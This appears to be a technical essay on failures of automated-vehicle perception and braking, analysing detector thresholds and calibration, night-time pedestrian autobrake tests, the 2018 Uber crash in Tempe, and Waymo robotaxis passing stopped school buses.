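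Rain on the lens can impair detection much more than rain in the air. In a small experiment, *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) counted a success when a detector found a pedestrian in three consecutive frames. The detector succeeded 100% of the time in dry weather and 8.3% of the time in rain. Blowing air across the camera raised the success rate in rain to 41.6%.

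A lower threshold recovers some of the missed objects but can also let through many false detections. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set a threshold for the detector YOLOv8x so that it would miss no more than 20% of objects on clear days. At night, the same threshold missed 28 to 36%. Lowering it enough to get back to 20% let through 43 to 117 false detections per image. These figures combine people, vehicles and two-wheelers. Even with the threshold at 0.001, 11 to 18% of objects had no matching detection, so no threshold could recover them.

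### What a score of 0.8 means

A detector is calibrated if the detections it scores at 0.8 are right 80% of the time, those it scores at 0.3 are right 30% of the time, and so on. To measure this, researchers sort the detections into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with the share that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each bin:

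ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |share right_b − average score_b|

Here n_b is the number of detections in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose a detector reports 100 people. It scores 60 at 0.9, but only 42 of those (70%) are real. It scores the other 40 at 0.3, and 12 of those (30%) are real. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12, all of it from overconfidence in the high scores.

*The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a paper on infrared person detection, traces the modern form of ECE to Guo and colleagues, who concluded that deep networks are systematically overconfident. To correct this, they proposed temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Detectors are harder to calibrate than networks that only label whole images, because a detection can have the right label but a badly placed box.

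A model that is well calibrated on one set of images may be poorly calibrated when the weather changes. Taylor and colleagues trained a second model to convert YOLOv8x's outputs into probabilities. On ordinary driving images, its calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points. In real fog, however, detections to which it gave a probability of about 9% were correct 17% of the time. This underconfidence is more dangerous here than overconfidence, because software relying on the model would discard detections it should keep.

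Calibration also doesn't account for the people a detector misses. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that missed objects have no confidence score, so they need separate treatment. A detector that finds only half the pedestrians can be perfectly calibrated on that half. In the 25 mph run toward the stop sign, the detector produced no score to calibrate until the car was too close.

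### How sure the car should be before it brakes

Suppose the scores are calibrated, and the software puts the probability of a person in the car's path at p. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. If the car does not brake, the expected cost is p·M. If it brakes, and braking prevents the collision, the expected cost is (1 − p)·F. Braking is the better choice when

(1 − p)·F < p·M

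which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever p is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) minimises expected loss in the same way and gives an example ratio of 10, which puts the threshold at about 9%. Taylor and colleagues use the same rule to decide which detections to keep.

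The formula also works backwards. A braking threshold of 0.75 would be right only if a false alarm cost three times as much as a miss, and a threshold of 0.25, the default in widely used YOLO software, implies that a miss costs only three times as much as a false alarm. It is hard to defend either ratio when the miss is a pedestrian. (The stop-sign study applied 0.75 to an average of five scores and never proposed it as a rule for braking.)

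Developers still have good reasons to set the threshold well above 0.1%. The detector that Taylor and colleagues used kept every box scoring at least 0.001, about 153 per training image. A car that treated those scores as probabilities and braked for any box in its path would brake almost constantly. Better calibration would remove many of these boxes, but probabilities this small are difficult to check, because an engineer should expect to find only one real person among 1,000 detections with a true probability of 0.1%.

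Each false alarm also does more harm as false alarms become more frequent, until the car is unusable. *Vision Zero* (2019) explains that developers tune automatic emergency braking to give extremely few false alarms, because a sudden stop is frightening and dangerous, and that they accept more misses in return. Uber had a similar worry when it suppressed emergency braking in its test cars.

A car can wait for another scan and decide with better evidence, but the formula treats braking as a single decision. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a backup brake that generally waits for several consecutive scans to show danger. In simulated crossings, it braked needlessly in only 1.12% of harmless cases, but it braked in only 76% of the cases where a collision was avoidable (26,276 of 34,663). The design relies on the main driving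 system to deal with most of the others, which is reasonable only if that system doesn't miss the same people.

A car can use different thresholds for different responses. *Vision Zero* proposes earlier, smoother braking, which surprises nobody and so makes each false alarm less harmful. The formula therefore gives this kind of braking a lower threshold. A car could ease off the accelerator at a probability of 2% and save the emergency stop for much stronger evidence.

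A second sensor can also justify a low threshold. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) uses a camera to confirm obstacles that a radar has already found, with a threshold of only 0.025. The camera confirmed 99.4% of the real obstacles. But in the evening, street lights and reflective surfaces caused false confirmations, and only 27% of the camera's confirmations were correct, compared with about 77% in daytime.

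### Pedestrian dummies at night

Outsiders can't inspect the thresholds in cars on sale, but they can test how the cars respond. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation that rates cars, uses dummies to test pedestrian automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance feature in ordinary cars. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reports that in the first night-time ratings, the worst 2022 models barely slowed, or did not slow at all, before hitting the dummy in several tests.

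Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested whether better street lighting and more visible clothing would help cars brake automatically for pedestrians at night. They drove a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester at 25 mph toward an adult dummy crossing the road from either side. The dummy wore black, white, black trousers with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, which help human drivers recognise a person's movements. The crosswalk had no lighting, 10 lux, or the 20 lux that the US government recommends. They ran each combination up to three times from each side with low beams, and also tested high beams with the dummy in black and the street lighting off.

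The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 runs. The Honda hit it in 84% of its runs and the Mazda in 88%, while the Subaru hit it once in 53 runs. The table shows how much the Honda and Mazda slowed on average before impact, as published in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A figure of 100% would mean the car always stopped in time.

| Car and street lighting (low beams) | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
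|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

With high beams on and the dummy in black, the Honda slowed by 40% and the Mazda by 68%, much more than either did with low beams on the same unlit road. The Subaru's only collision happened with the reflective strips and 10 lux of lighting, and it still slowed by 82%.

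The two cars that ignored the strips had both slowed for a dummy in plain black under street lighting. They didn't slow at all once bright strips were added to the black clothing, so too little light can't explain the result. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have processed the strips as separate pieces instead of one human shape, though they say the cause is unclear. If they are right, this is only loosely a case of low-confidence sensing, because the camera picked up plenty of evidence that something was there and the software failed to recognise it as a person. Radar did not reliably make up for this, since two of the three cars tested had it, including at least one of the two that ignored the strips.

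The tests used only three cars, with few runs per combination, so some of the odder differences may be chance, such as the Honda doing worse for white clothing when the light doubled. IIHS also notes that road workers usually wear strips on bright orange or yellow, not black, so the result may not apply to them. The zeros are less likely to be chance, because they appear at every lighting level in two cars from different manufacturers.

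The choice of test dummy may be part of the problem. The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating at night, one step below the top, in the standard IIHS test, where the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that standardised dummies may encourage manufacturers to design for the dummy, and recommend that testers vary the clothing. Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in darkness. IIHS reports that pedestrian emergency braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads.

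These tests measured speed, not confidence scores, so they cannot show whether the Honda's software never detected the dummy wearing strips or detected it with a score just below the braking threshold. If the score was just too low, Honda could fix the problem by lowering the threshold, though that would cause more false alarms. Honda would have to retrain the detector or change the sensors if the software never detected the dummy.

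## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) calls hers the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle. The software's record of what it detected is public, unlike the records from the dummy tests.

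The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own automated driving system, with a lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. Uber was still developing the system, so an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over when it made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but does not assign blame, obtained the system's data from Uber. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs what the car detected and when. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the agency's conclusions about the causes.

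The road was dry and had working street lamps. Herzberg set out from the median, on the car's left, and had to cross two turning lanes and a through lane to reach the car's lane. The car was doing about 45 mph, the speed limit. Its radar detected her from about 350 feet (107 metres). A car at 45 mph needs about 35 metres to stop if it takes half a second to react and brakes at 8 m/s².

### What the car recorded

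The table follows the timeline NTSB drew up from Uber's data. The system labels unknown objects "other". NTSB lists only changes, so each label and prediction holds until a later row replaces it.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Radar estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other (lidar) | Static | Software treats her as a new object with no history |
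| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static | New label, no history |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | Label unchanged, so history is available |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and left through lane | No history after each switch |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Static | New label, no history |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | Label unchanged |
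| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane | Steering plan no longer works; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane | Delay ends; alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | | | Operator takes the wheel, which disengages the system |
| 0.7 after | 37 | | | Operator brakes |

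Herzberg's movement was much simpler than these predictions. According to NTSB, she was about 10 feet from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before impact and had just entered the left through lane at 3.9 seconds. The lane widths in the final report put the edge of that lane about 20 feet from the kerb, so she covered roughly 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, or 5.8 feet per second. At that pace she would have reached the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, the same time the software first recorded her as partly in it. This rough calculation assumes she walked straight across at a steady speed. If it is about right, extending a straight line through her first few positions would have predicted the collision almost four seconds ahead.

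### Why the software expected her to stay out of the way

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history, meaning its earlier positions. The software assigned the goal based on the object's label and location, so a vehicle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of driving along that lane. When the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history in its predictions.

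This rule explains the pattern in the table. Each time the lidar data produced a new label for Herzberg, the software treated her as an object with only one recorded position and predicted that she would stay there. If the label lasted a moment longer, the software gave her the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the left through lane, parallel to the car. The software gave objects labelled "other" no goal, treated them as static, and ignored them as obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path.

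The software lost its estimate of Herzberg's speed before any of these switches. The radar had made this estimate 5.6 seconds before impact, but when the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software did not connect the two detections. It treated her as a new, unknown object whose speed it could not determine.

The discarded history explains only part of the failure. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "bicycle". Herzberg walked about six feet to the right in that time, yet the software kept predicting that the bicycle would travel along the left lane. It seems to have given more weight to the bicycle's assumed goal than to a full second of sideways movement. This is an inference, since the NTSB warns that prediction depended on many factors its table leaves out. But it suggests that keeping the history would have helped only if the software had also given it enough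 weight.

The label "pedestrian" would not have solved the problem immediately either. The software assigned pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet away. It could still use a person's speed and direction to predict that they would cross elsewhere, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. People crossing mid-block therefore depended on a stable label more than anyone else.

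Uber had good reason to expect jaywalkers. Its cars had driven this test route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber's training course had operators practise for encounters with them. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

It is less clear why the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. Both NTSB reports say in one passage that this was because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. But the final report also says that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking, so the lack of a crosswalk better explains why it didn't give her that goal than why it didn't label her a pedestrian. The bicycle may have been the reason, since a person pushing one doesn't look much like either an ordinary walker or a rider.

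The software's errors continued after Herzberg entered the car's lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it classified her as a static object and planned to pass to her right, though she was walking in that direction. At 1.2 seconds, it classified her as a bicycle again and placed her fully in the car's path. But the goal it assigned to a bicycle in a traffic lane was to travel along the lane, so it had apparently detected the danger from her position without identifying that she was crossing.

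### One second without braking

Uber had limited the system's braking to a maximum deceleration of 7 m/s² and a maximum jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, of 5 m/s³. At that jerk limit, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum deceleration. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software classed the situation as an emergency.

In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression, and told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to notice a real hazard and take over during that second, but the car gave no signal that the delay had begun.

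If the car could now avoid the collision without exceeding the limits, it braked as hard as necessary. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make an impact less severe.

As the NTSB describes them, these rules gave the car very little chance of saving anyone. The software treated a situation as an emergency only if the permitted braking was already too weak to prevent a collision. After the one-second delay, the car would be closer, and the permitted braking would normally fall even further short. The car could therefore brake hard after the delay only if the person had moved or the software had changed its estimate of the danger; otherwise, emergency braking was up to the operator.

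In Tempe, the delay lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car travelled about 19 of the remaining 22 metres in that time. The alarm then sounded, leaving the operator 0.2 seconds to react.

### What braking would have achieved

NTSB did not publish the impact speed that earlier braking would have produced, but its data are good enough for an estimate. At 1.2 seconds the car was doing 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s. Its recorded speeds from then on put it about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. If it had braked at a constant 7 m/s² from that moment, its speed v on reaching Herzberg would have been

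v = √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 m/s

or about 17 mph.

The jerk limit changes the result considerably. Under it, the deceleration after t seconds is 5t, so the distance covered is 19.3t − 5t³/6 and the speed is 19.3 − 5t²/2. The car covers 22.3 metres in 1.24 seconds and is still travelling at 15.5 m/s, or about 35 mph. The table adds two other cases, one with the higher jerk limit that Uber adopted after the crash and one with 0.92 g, the average deceleration that police found the car could achieve on that road.

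| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What actually happened | 39 mph |
| 7 m/s², jerk limit 5 m/s³ | about 35 mph |
| 7 m/s², jerk limit 20 m/s³ | about 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | about 17 mph |
| 0.92 g at once | stops about 1.5 metres short |

Apart from the first row, these figures are calculations, not NTSB findings. They assume that the software and brakes respond without delay and that Herzberg is still in the way when the car arrives. They also assume that the car was not already slowing. In fact, it was slowing gently for a right turn at the next junction, which would take three or four mph off the 35 mph figure.

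The second assumption may be wrong, because she was almost out of the car's path when it hit her. Macrae cites a police calculation that she had to walk another 2.1 feet to get clear, which would have taken less than 0.4 seconds at her estimated pace. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have delayed the car by slightly more than that, so it might have missed her. Braking with the lower jerk limit would have delayed it by a few hundredths of a second. The police figure and the walking speed are too uncertain to show that she would have lived.

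Removing the one-second delay, which accounts of the crash often emphasize, would have done little by itself. The car would still not have braked hard, because the permitted braking could not have prevented the collision. Even if Uber had also allowed braking to soften an impact, the jerk limit would have kept the speed at about 35 mph.

A correct prediction would have made more difference than any of the emergency rules. From 45 mph, the car could stop in about 42 metres without exceeding either of Uber's limits, and it was still that far away about 2.2 seconds before impact. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the software was predicting that a bicycle would ride up the left lane. If it had predicted that the bicycle would cross, the car could have stopped before any emergency arose.

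### The Volvo brakes that Uber switched off

Volvo sells the XC90 with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which can respond to pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and would probably have interfered with each other, and because the car's brake module could not prioritize between two braking commands.

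Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, changing Herzberg's speed and angle. Volvo's system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. When the driver did not react, the car missed her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It missed her because it slowed down enough for her to walk clear, as the police calculation would suggest.

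The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The simulated outcome was also slightly better than the system's stated limits. According to NTSB, pedestrian braking worked at up to 43 mph and could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph, which would leave 15 mph. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, ran a physical test, driving the same model at the same speed toward a dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed course. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. NTSB concluded only that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

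In the simulation, Volvo's system began braking just 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency. Volvo's system was simpler and had far less information about the road, but it could brake hard as soon as it detected a collision course. By switching it off, Uber removed a backup whose main advantage was that it did not follow Uber's braking rules.

### Uber's changes and its replay

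Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then its software kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it and used them to predict its path. The software could also predict that a pedestrian intended to cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had removed action suppression, allowed emergency braking to soften an impact, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. It moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's warning and braking systems could stay on.

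Uber reported that false alarms had not increased since it removed the delay. That is reassuring for a car driving at 25 mph on one short loop, but it is much weaker evidence for 45 mph, where a car has to judge hazards from farther away and a needless emergency stop is more dangerous.

At the NTSB's request, Uber also tested how the changes would have affected the Tempe crash by running the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software. The software correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross in front of the car and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, which would have prevented the crash.

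The replay is good evidence that the sensors had collected enough information, because the new software used the same data. It is weaker evidence about which fix mattered. The September version included changes that Uber did not list. It also labelled Herzberg correctly from early on, so the replay did not test whether the new handling of tracking history works when the label keeps changing. Uber also ran the test itself, on a case its engineers had studied closely. Replaying the data with one change at a time would have been more informative, but the NTSB reports no such test.

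### The operator and the company

The NTSB decided that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. A camera inside the car showed her looking down toward the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet Uber used to communicate with operators. But the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time, and a video service's records showed that her account had been streaming a television show for the whole trip.

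An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash or reduced its severity. In a police test on the same stretch of road at night, an officer driving slowly toward a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle could see her from 637 feet away. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time.

The NTSB also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators weakly, and lacking measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all of these failures to an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

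The operator's behaviour is less surprising given how often she had driven the route and how loosely Uber supervised its operators. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber originally put two people in each car, but in autumn 2017 it cut this to one, partly so that it could run more cars. Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but Uber rarely reviewed the video. When it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking its phone rules. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had ever checked this operator's recordings.

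Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University whose company advises developers, thinks the lesson of the crash is that Uber lacked the safety culture to manage both technical defects and operator distraction. In *The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality*, he argues that a test car is certain to have defects, because testing is meant to reveal them, and that the human operator is there to keep people safe from them. Fixing this car's tracking and classification errors would therefore not prevent the next death in testing. He also argues that complacency is the expected result of asking someone to supervise a machine that usually works.

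The NTSB's probable cause is convincing for test cars. If Uber had kept a second person in the car and reviewed its videos, Herzberg might well have survived with the same software. But the argument depends on there being an operator, and a robotaxi has none. When a car drives alone, classification and prediction errors like these cause a collision unless another automatic system intervenes. The probable cause explains why Uber's testing killed someone much better than it explains why the car failed to avoid her.

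Macrae reanalysed 48 public reports on the crash and gives priority to neither the software nor the operator. He describes a "failure cascade" in which the software's changing label for the pedestrian prevented a correct prediction, the late prediction left no time for gentle braking, and the emergency rules then blocked hard braking. He uses "hazard masking" for design features that hid the danger from the system itself, including the loss of the pedestrian's tracking history. Macrae calls his framework provisional because it comes from a single case. Because it accommodates every cause, it also doesn't show which fix would have helped most. The braking calculations partly answer that question. A correct prediction as late as 2.2 seconds before impact could have let the car stop in time, but at 1.2 seconds, braking within Uber's limits could at most have made the collision slightly slower.

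### Which class of failure it was

Residual malfunction is the easiest class to exclude. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance. The system could have missed a fault, and the NTSB does not say why the software disengaged itself about 19 minutes before the crash, shortly before the operator switched it back on. But the system's design explains every step in the timeline without an unknown fault.

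Low-confidence sensing only partly fits this crash. The radar and lidar detected Herzberg in good time and the system tracked her until the impact, so the car had plenty of evidence that something was there, though its evidence of what she was may have been weak. She becomes visible in the forward camera's video only about 2 seconds before impact, but investigators found the street much brighter than the video suggests. The NTSB attributes all the labels in its timeline to radar or lidar and does not report confidence scores, so the cameras' contribution is unknown.

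The sensors also gave conflicting signals. The radar-based label was "vehicle", the first lidar-based label was "other", and the lidar-based labels then contradicted one another for more than three seconds. These conflicts became dangerous because the software discarded its record of the object's movement whenever the label changed. Had it kept that record, the conflicts need not have been fatal, because every label referred to an object moving steadily toward the car's lane.

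The crash is therefore best described as a memory conflict set off by mixed signals. It was also a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448, because the software dropped the history as Uber had designed it to. The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk.

That description covers the crash only up to 1.2 seconds before impact. From then on, the software located Herzberg correctly and detected that a collision was imminent, but it did not brake hard because it was programmed not to. That part of the failure fits none of the four classes.

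## Waymo and stopped school buses in Austin, 2025 and 2026

A person can also give a self-driving car information that contradicts its sensors. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car prompted a remote worker to check whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered that they were not, and the car drove past the bus without hitting anyone. School districts in Austin and Atlanta have counted more than 30 cases of Waymos passing stopped buses, but this is the only one in which investigators have documented a wrong answer from a human.

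### The bus on East Oltorf Street

The sequence of events comes from preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It was a clear day and the road was dry. The school bus had stopped in the right westbound lane of an undivided road. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms (signs that swing out from the driver's side) were extended. Texas law requires drivers approaching a bus in these conditions to stop and stay stopped.

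1. The Waymo, which was empty and heading east in the left through lane, was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three vehicles passed the bus in the left westbound lane, between the bus and the Waymo's side of the road.
3. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus in the right eastbound lane.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
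6. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same.

Five other vehicles therefore broke the same law at the same stop. The Reuters report *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (The Star, 2026) attributes the Waymo's question to these passing vehicles. The NTSB gives only the order of events. If Reuters is right, other drivers' violations led the software to ask about a signal it had already obeyed.

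NTSB has not published the car's own estimate of the probability that the lights were on. If that probability was high, the agent contradicted the sensors and the software wrongly followed the agent. If it was close to 50%, the sensor data was inconclusive and the agent gave the wrong answer, which makes the event partly a case of low-confidence sensing.

It is also unclear why the agent said no. The question had two parts, so "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. Passing traffic may have hidden the stop arms for a moment. The NTSB is still investigating the probable cause.

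### What the agent sees and who decides

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that agents answer specific requests from the automated driving system and do not watch vehicles continuously. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), an agent can view live video from the car's outside cameras, rewind it, and look at a 3D picture of what the car perceives around it. In most exchanges, the car sends a question and the agent answers it, such as which lane the cones close at a construction site. In harder cases the agent can propose a path or tell the car to use a particular lane. The agent does not steer or brake, and Waymo says the car keeps using its own sensor data while it waits for an answer and after it gets one.

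Waymo also says that the car can reject what the agent tells it. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says that Aurora's self-driving trucks would likewise reject an unsafe recommendation. May Mobility, a robotaxi operator, says in a letter published with Aurora's that its system must validate and approve every suggestion.

A car can most easily reject bad advice that would make it hit something, because it can check the proposed path against the objects it detects. In Austin the path was presumably clear, so a collision check would not have stopped the car. The danger was that a child might step into the road, which is why the law makes drivers wait even when the road looks empty. To reject the agent's answer, the software needed high confidence that the signals were active, which was the question it had sent to the agent.

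*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, draws on letters from seven companies and concludes that the January event casts doubt on their assurances. Waymo's car did not reject the agent's wrong answer in that event, though it may reject others. The senator's office also asks whether a slow connection or an agent without an American driving licence could explain the mistake. About half of Waymo's agents work abroad and need only a local licence, but this agent was in Michigan. Waymo puts the median one-way delay to its American centres at about 150 milliseconds. The stop arms were still out when the car moved, so a delay that short is unlikely to explain the mistake.

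None of the seven companies would tell the senator how often their agents intervene, so nobody outside Waymo can calculate how often its agents are wrong.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who wrote about the Uber crash, questions whether the agent is only an adviser. He argues that a Waymo could be said to drop to driver assistance for a few tens of seconds while it requests help. Waymo maintains that its software is always in control. In January the software did all the driving, but it relied on the agent for the fact that determined whether it should drive.

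### Whose answer should count

Waymo could design its cars to follow the agent, follow their own sensors, or follow whichever of the two is more cautious.

A car that follows a human agent's instructions can get through scenes its software does not understand, but it also acts directly on any mistake the agent makes. Human instructions can also go out of date. In November 2026, Waymo issued a recall after a collision in which its car had followed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

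Having the car follow its sensors over the agent's answer protects against a careless agent, but it makes asking the agent nearly pointless. The car asks when its sensor data is inconclusive, so it would then be relying on that same data.

A better rule would combine both sources. Suppose the car puts the probability of active signals at p. Suppose also that agents wrongly answer "No" to 2% of buses with active signals, and rightly answer "No" to 98% of the others. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

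0.02p / (0.02p + 0.98(1 − p))

If the car initially estimated a 50% probability that the bus was loading, the agent's answer lowers it to 2%. If the initial estimate was 95%, the probability is still 28%. The rule for braking under uncertainty applies here too. If passing a loading bus is 20 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should wait whenever the probability is above about 5%, so it would accept the agent's answer in the first case and wait in the second. If passing is 100 times as bad, it should wait in both.

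These error rates are invented, and the formula assumes the agent and the software make independent mistakes. They probably don't, because the agent works from the same cameras and can see the software's picture of the scene.

The third design, in which the car waits if either source indicates active signals, needs no probabilities. But it can block traffic, which can be serious when many cars hesitate at once. Waymo told California's utilities regulator that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, 829 Waymos drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. If they had all asked at the same moment, 70 agents would have had about 12 cars each.

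Waiting at a school bus is much less disruptive. Children usually board within a minute or two, and the disagreement ends when the driver retracts the stop arms. If a bus breaks down with its lights on, the car could ask a second agent after a few minutes. The most cautious answer therefore seems the right default here, though it would be a poor rule for every dark traffic light in a city.

### The defect behind the December 2025 recall

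Waymo had already traced an earlier group of violations to a different conflict, inside its own software. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that its cars are designed not to block "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software determined that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

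The car had enough evidence, since it had recognised the bus and begun to yield. Extended stop arms signal that a bus will stay where it is, but the software acted as if the car were holding the bus up by waiting. This was loosely a case of conflicting signals, because the visible stop arms contradicted the software's prediction of what the bus would do. It was also a functional insufficiency, because Waymo had not made the duty to remain stopped override the priority rule.

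A violation in Atlanta on 22 September led NHTSA to investigate. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened the case, a Waymo approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to students who were getting off.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The new software prevents a car that has stopped for a school bus from driving on to clear the way. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which it owned and had already updated. It linked 12 citations, dated 25 September to 14 November, to the defect.

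In a letter to Waymo, the Austin school district listed more violations, 19 by 20 November, or about 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025). In one, a Waymo drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Five of the 19 came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five cars may not yet have had the update, since the rollout took until 17 November.

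The defect cannot easily explain all the violations in Atlanta either. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) reports six between May and 11 November. Waymo says the behaviour first appeared with the August release and dates the first known event to 22 September, so any violation in May must have had another cause.

Austin ISD asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when its school buses ran. Topka (2025), head of NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo in an email whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its fixes sufficient. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that Waymo could instead have put safety drivers in the cars or used school bus tracking apps to keep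 away from the buses.

### Violations after the fix

Waymo received its 20th citation on 1 December, two weeks after it had finished the update, Austin ISD told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The bus had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute, according to a district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, so the lights had not just come on when the Waymo reached it. But the timing does not show whether the old defect, a new one or a remote agent was responsible.

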